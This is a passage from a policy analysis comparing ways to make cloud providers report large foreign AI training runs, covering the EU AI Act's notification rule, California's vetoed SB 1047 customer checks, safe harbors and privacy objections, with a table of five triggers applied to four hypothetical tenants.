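The EU's AI Act already puts a similar duty on developers. In the Act, "provider" means the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market, not the cloud company. A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, if its model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Order 14110. A laboratory running 25,000 H100s at 35 percent utilization would cross the Act's threshold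 in about two weeks.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires notice within two weeks after the model meets the requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met". The phrase doesn't specify who must know or how certain they must be. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret it to mean that a developer may have to give notice before training ends if it can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold. This standard is closer to constructive knowledge than to the awareness in BIS's definition, and "reasonably likely" is a lower bar than "a high probability".

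The guidelines also make it hard for a developer to delay the notice by not calculating a model's total computing. They tell developers to estimate that total before the main training run begins. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold should keep checking its actual use. The Commission considers this reasonable because developers must reserve computing in advance, so they can know early whether they will cross the threshold. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can itself classify the model and fine the company, a power it has had since 2 August 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

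A cloud provider could not make the same estimate because it sees the reservation but not the plan for the model. A cloud rule could still use the same timing by making a report due two weeks after a tenant signs a contract large enough to cross the threshold. The EU rule also doesn't cover every developer. A foreign laboratory that trains a model for its own government and never offers it in Europe does not have to notify the Commission.

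### Set questions for large customers

A rule can also require providers to question every customer above a certain size. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, a 2024 bill mainly about the developers of large models, would have imposed this duty on anyone operating a large computing cluster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 (CalMatters, *SB 1047*, 2024).

The duty would have applied when a customer used enough computing to train a "covered model". Initially, this meant a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, or one made by further training a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The operator needed written procedures to:

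- obtain the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- repeat the checks before each use if the customer came back for that much computing again
- record the IP addresses the customer used, with dates and times
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request
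- be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly

Unlike BIS's definition of knowledge, SB 1047's requirement to "assess" a customer's intention would have covered a provider that never thinks about a tenant's work. Such a provider would have broken the law by not making the assessment, whether or not the tenant was training anything. The duty covered American as well as foreign customers, so providers would not have needed to work out who was foreign before asking.

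SB 1047 required no routine report. The Attorney General would have seen the records only after asking for them, and would first have had to suspect that an operator had a customer worth asking about. The bill was therefore better for investigating a known problem than for discovering training runs. Honest customers would also have had less reason to leave, since their answers would not have gone to the government automatically. Penalties were small, at up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for each later one and $10 million in total for related violations. They might still have been enough to make operators comply, because asking customers for information would have cost an operator much less than reporting it.

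The main failure is that the bill set no standard for "assess", so it was unclear whether an operator had to compare a customer's answers with the customer's power use or could simply write them down. A reseller could have truthfully answered that it planned no training, and the operator would not have had to ask about the reseller's own customers.

The size conditions were also narrow. A "computing cluster" had to be able to perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s using 16-bit arithmetic, or about 50,000 counting their faster 8-bit operations. A provider that rented out a separate cluster of 25,000 H100s would have had no duty to question the tenant, even though the tenant could train a covered model on it. The cost condition would have excluded more runs as chips became cheaper. If the price fell from $2 to $1 per chip-hour, the cost of 10²⁶ operations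 at realistic utilization would fall from about $159 million to about $79 million, below the $100 million minimum.

A high threshold spares small companies, because few of them could host a customer large enough to trigger SB 1047's questions. The Coalition reported one member's estimate that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up the identity checks in the 2024 proposal.

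### Protection for providers that look

A rule can also protect a provider from penalties if it asks tenants questions, compares the answers with its own records and reports what it finds, even if a tenant still deceives it. The rule could also protect the provider from lawsuits over a report, as banking law does for banks.

The best argument for such protection is that detection is imperfect. The earlier model, which used invented figures, assumed that looking always revealed the truth. Suppose instead that a provider's checks find four out of five reportable runs, and that the law presumes the provider knew about the ones it missed. Looking then costs the provider an expected $1.09 million, against $1.2 million for not looking. If the rule protects the provider when its checks miss a run, the expected cost of looking falls to $850,000, and the saving from looking rises from $110,000 to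 $350,000.

Protection alone does nothing if only actual knowledge counts, because a provider that doesn't look already faces no penalty. It can also reward poor checks. With the same protection, a provider whose checks find only half of the reportable runs pays $550,000, because it reports fewer runs and so loses fewer customers. A drafter therefore has to specify how good the checks must be, and a demanding standard may put providers off. Exporters disliked the safe harbor that BIS offered in 2004 partly because it took so much work to use.

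The Coalition's proposed safe harbors for identity checks show how low the standard could become. A provider could treat a customer as American if the customer signed up from a US IP address, gave a US billing address or stated that it was American. A customer abroad can get a US IP address by using a virtual private network (VPN) to send its traffic through a US server. For a foreign company, the provider could satisfy the duty to identify owners by making at least two good-faith requests during and after sign-up and then asking again each year, even if it never received an answer. Under Note 3 of the remote access rule, by contrast, an unanswered question counts against the seller.

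### Rules since 2025

The remote access rule combines a computing threshold with a knowledge standard and required questions, though it leads to license applications rather than reports on training runs. Malaysia may use an objective trigger. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A data center can measure both, so it could not avoid the duty by learning nothing about its tenants. The figures would show how much computing the country hosts, but not who is using it.

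California Governor Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). SB 53 regulates companies that develop the most advanced models but, unlike SB 1047, does not require operators of computing clusters to question their customers.

### The privacy case against looking

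Trade groups objected in 2024 that a duty to look for some customers means examining all of them. BSA pointed out that a provider cannot identify its foreign customers without checking its American ones. The Coalition warned that the 2024 proposal defined cloud services so loosely that someone starting a blog or storing family photographs might have to prove their identity. It wrote that the government should not make everyone "get a license to use the Internet", and argued that such rules would discourage people from using security tools, including those that help people resist oppressive governments.

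BSA also objected that when the US government collects broad information about American companies' customers, it weakens its case against other governments that demand the same from companies in their countries. A provider that started recording every tenant's power and network use to comply with one American rule would also have those records when police or foreign governments asked for them.

Inspecting what customers run is more intrusive than checking who they are. A provider that opened customers' files could see trade secrets, medical records and private messages. US courts can treat a search that the government requires a private company to carry out as the government's own, so a duty to read customers' files might also violate the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches without a warrant.

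The Coalition also cited a 2023 report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which concluded that checking foreign customers' identities was unlikely to reduce the abuse of American servers. That conclusion carries less weight for training reports, because it concerned hackers, who can rent a small server under a false name, while someone who wants 25,000 chips has to sign a very large contract.

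These objections are strong against universal identity checks and reading files, but much weaker against asking one company with 25,000 chips what it plans to do with them. A computing threshold is the least intrusive option for most customers, since the provider already has the billing records and need not question anyone below the threshold. The drawback is that the government would also receive the names and computing use of large tenants with nothing to report.

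### Four tenants under five triggers

The table compares five triggers for a rule requiring US providers to report any foreign customer's training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, assuming that providers obey the rule but don't use software to detect training. The 2024 definition is read here as requiring a provider to see a realistic prospect of training. Under the presumption, which follows Note 3, a provider counts as knowing about a run if a large tenant or its reseller will not supply evidence of who is using the chips and for what. The threshold is based on the maximum number of operations a foreign customer's chips could perform. Under certification, the provider relies on the user's signed statement about whether it is training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

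The first three of the four tenants use 25,000 H100s for 132 days. A foreign AI laboratory openly trains a new model. A shell company secretly does the same through a reseller in Singapore, which believes the company is rendering films but will not name it to the US provider. A third foreign company uses confidential computing to run a finished model for its users. It states truthfully that it is not training but offers no evidence. The fourth tenant, a foreign startup, uses 200 H100s for 30 days to adapt a small model for hospitals.

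| Tenant | Actual knowledge | 2024 definition | Presumed knowledge | Threshold | Customer certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open foreign laboratory | Correct report | Correct report | Correct report | Correct report | Correct report |
| Shell company using a reseller | Missed | Missed | Report, but naming only the reseller | Report, but naming only the reseller | Missed, because the company lies |
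| Large tenant in confidential computing | Correctly no report | Correctly no report | Needless report | Needless report | Correctly no report |
| Small startup | Correctly no report | Correctly no report | Correctly no report | Correctly no report | Correctly no report |

Under the presumption, the provider could avoid the needless report by showing from power and network records, which confidential computing does not hide, that the confidential tenant was not training. It could not avoid the needless report under the threshold, which applies regardless of purpose. If the tenant were training a model and lying about it, both reports would be correct, and the other three triggers would miss the run.

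If "could result" in the 2024 proposal is read literally, the provider would report both the shell company's reseller and the confidential tenant, much as it would under the threshold. Even if the startup were adapting its model to break into hospital computers, none of the five triggers would cover it, because its chips could perform at most about 0.5% of 10²⁶ operations.
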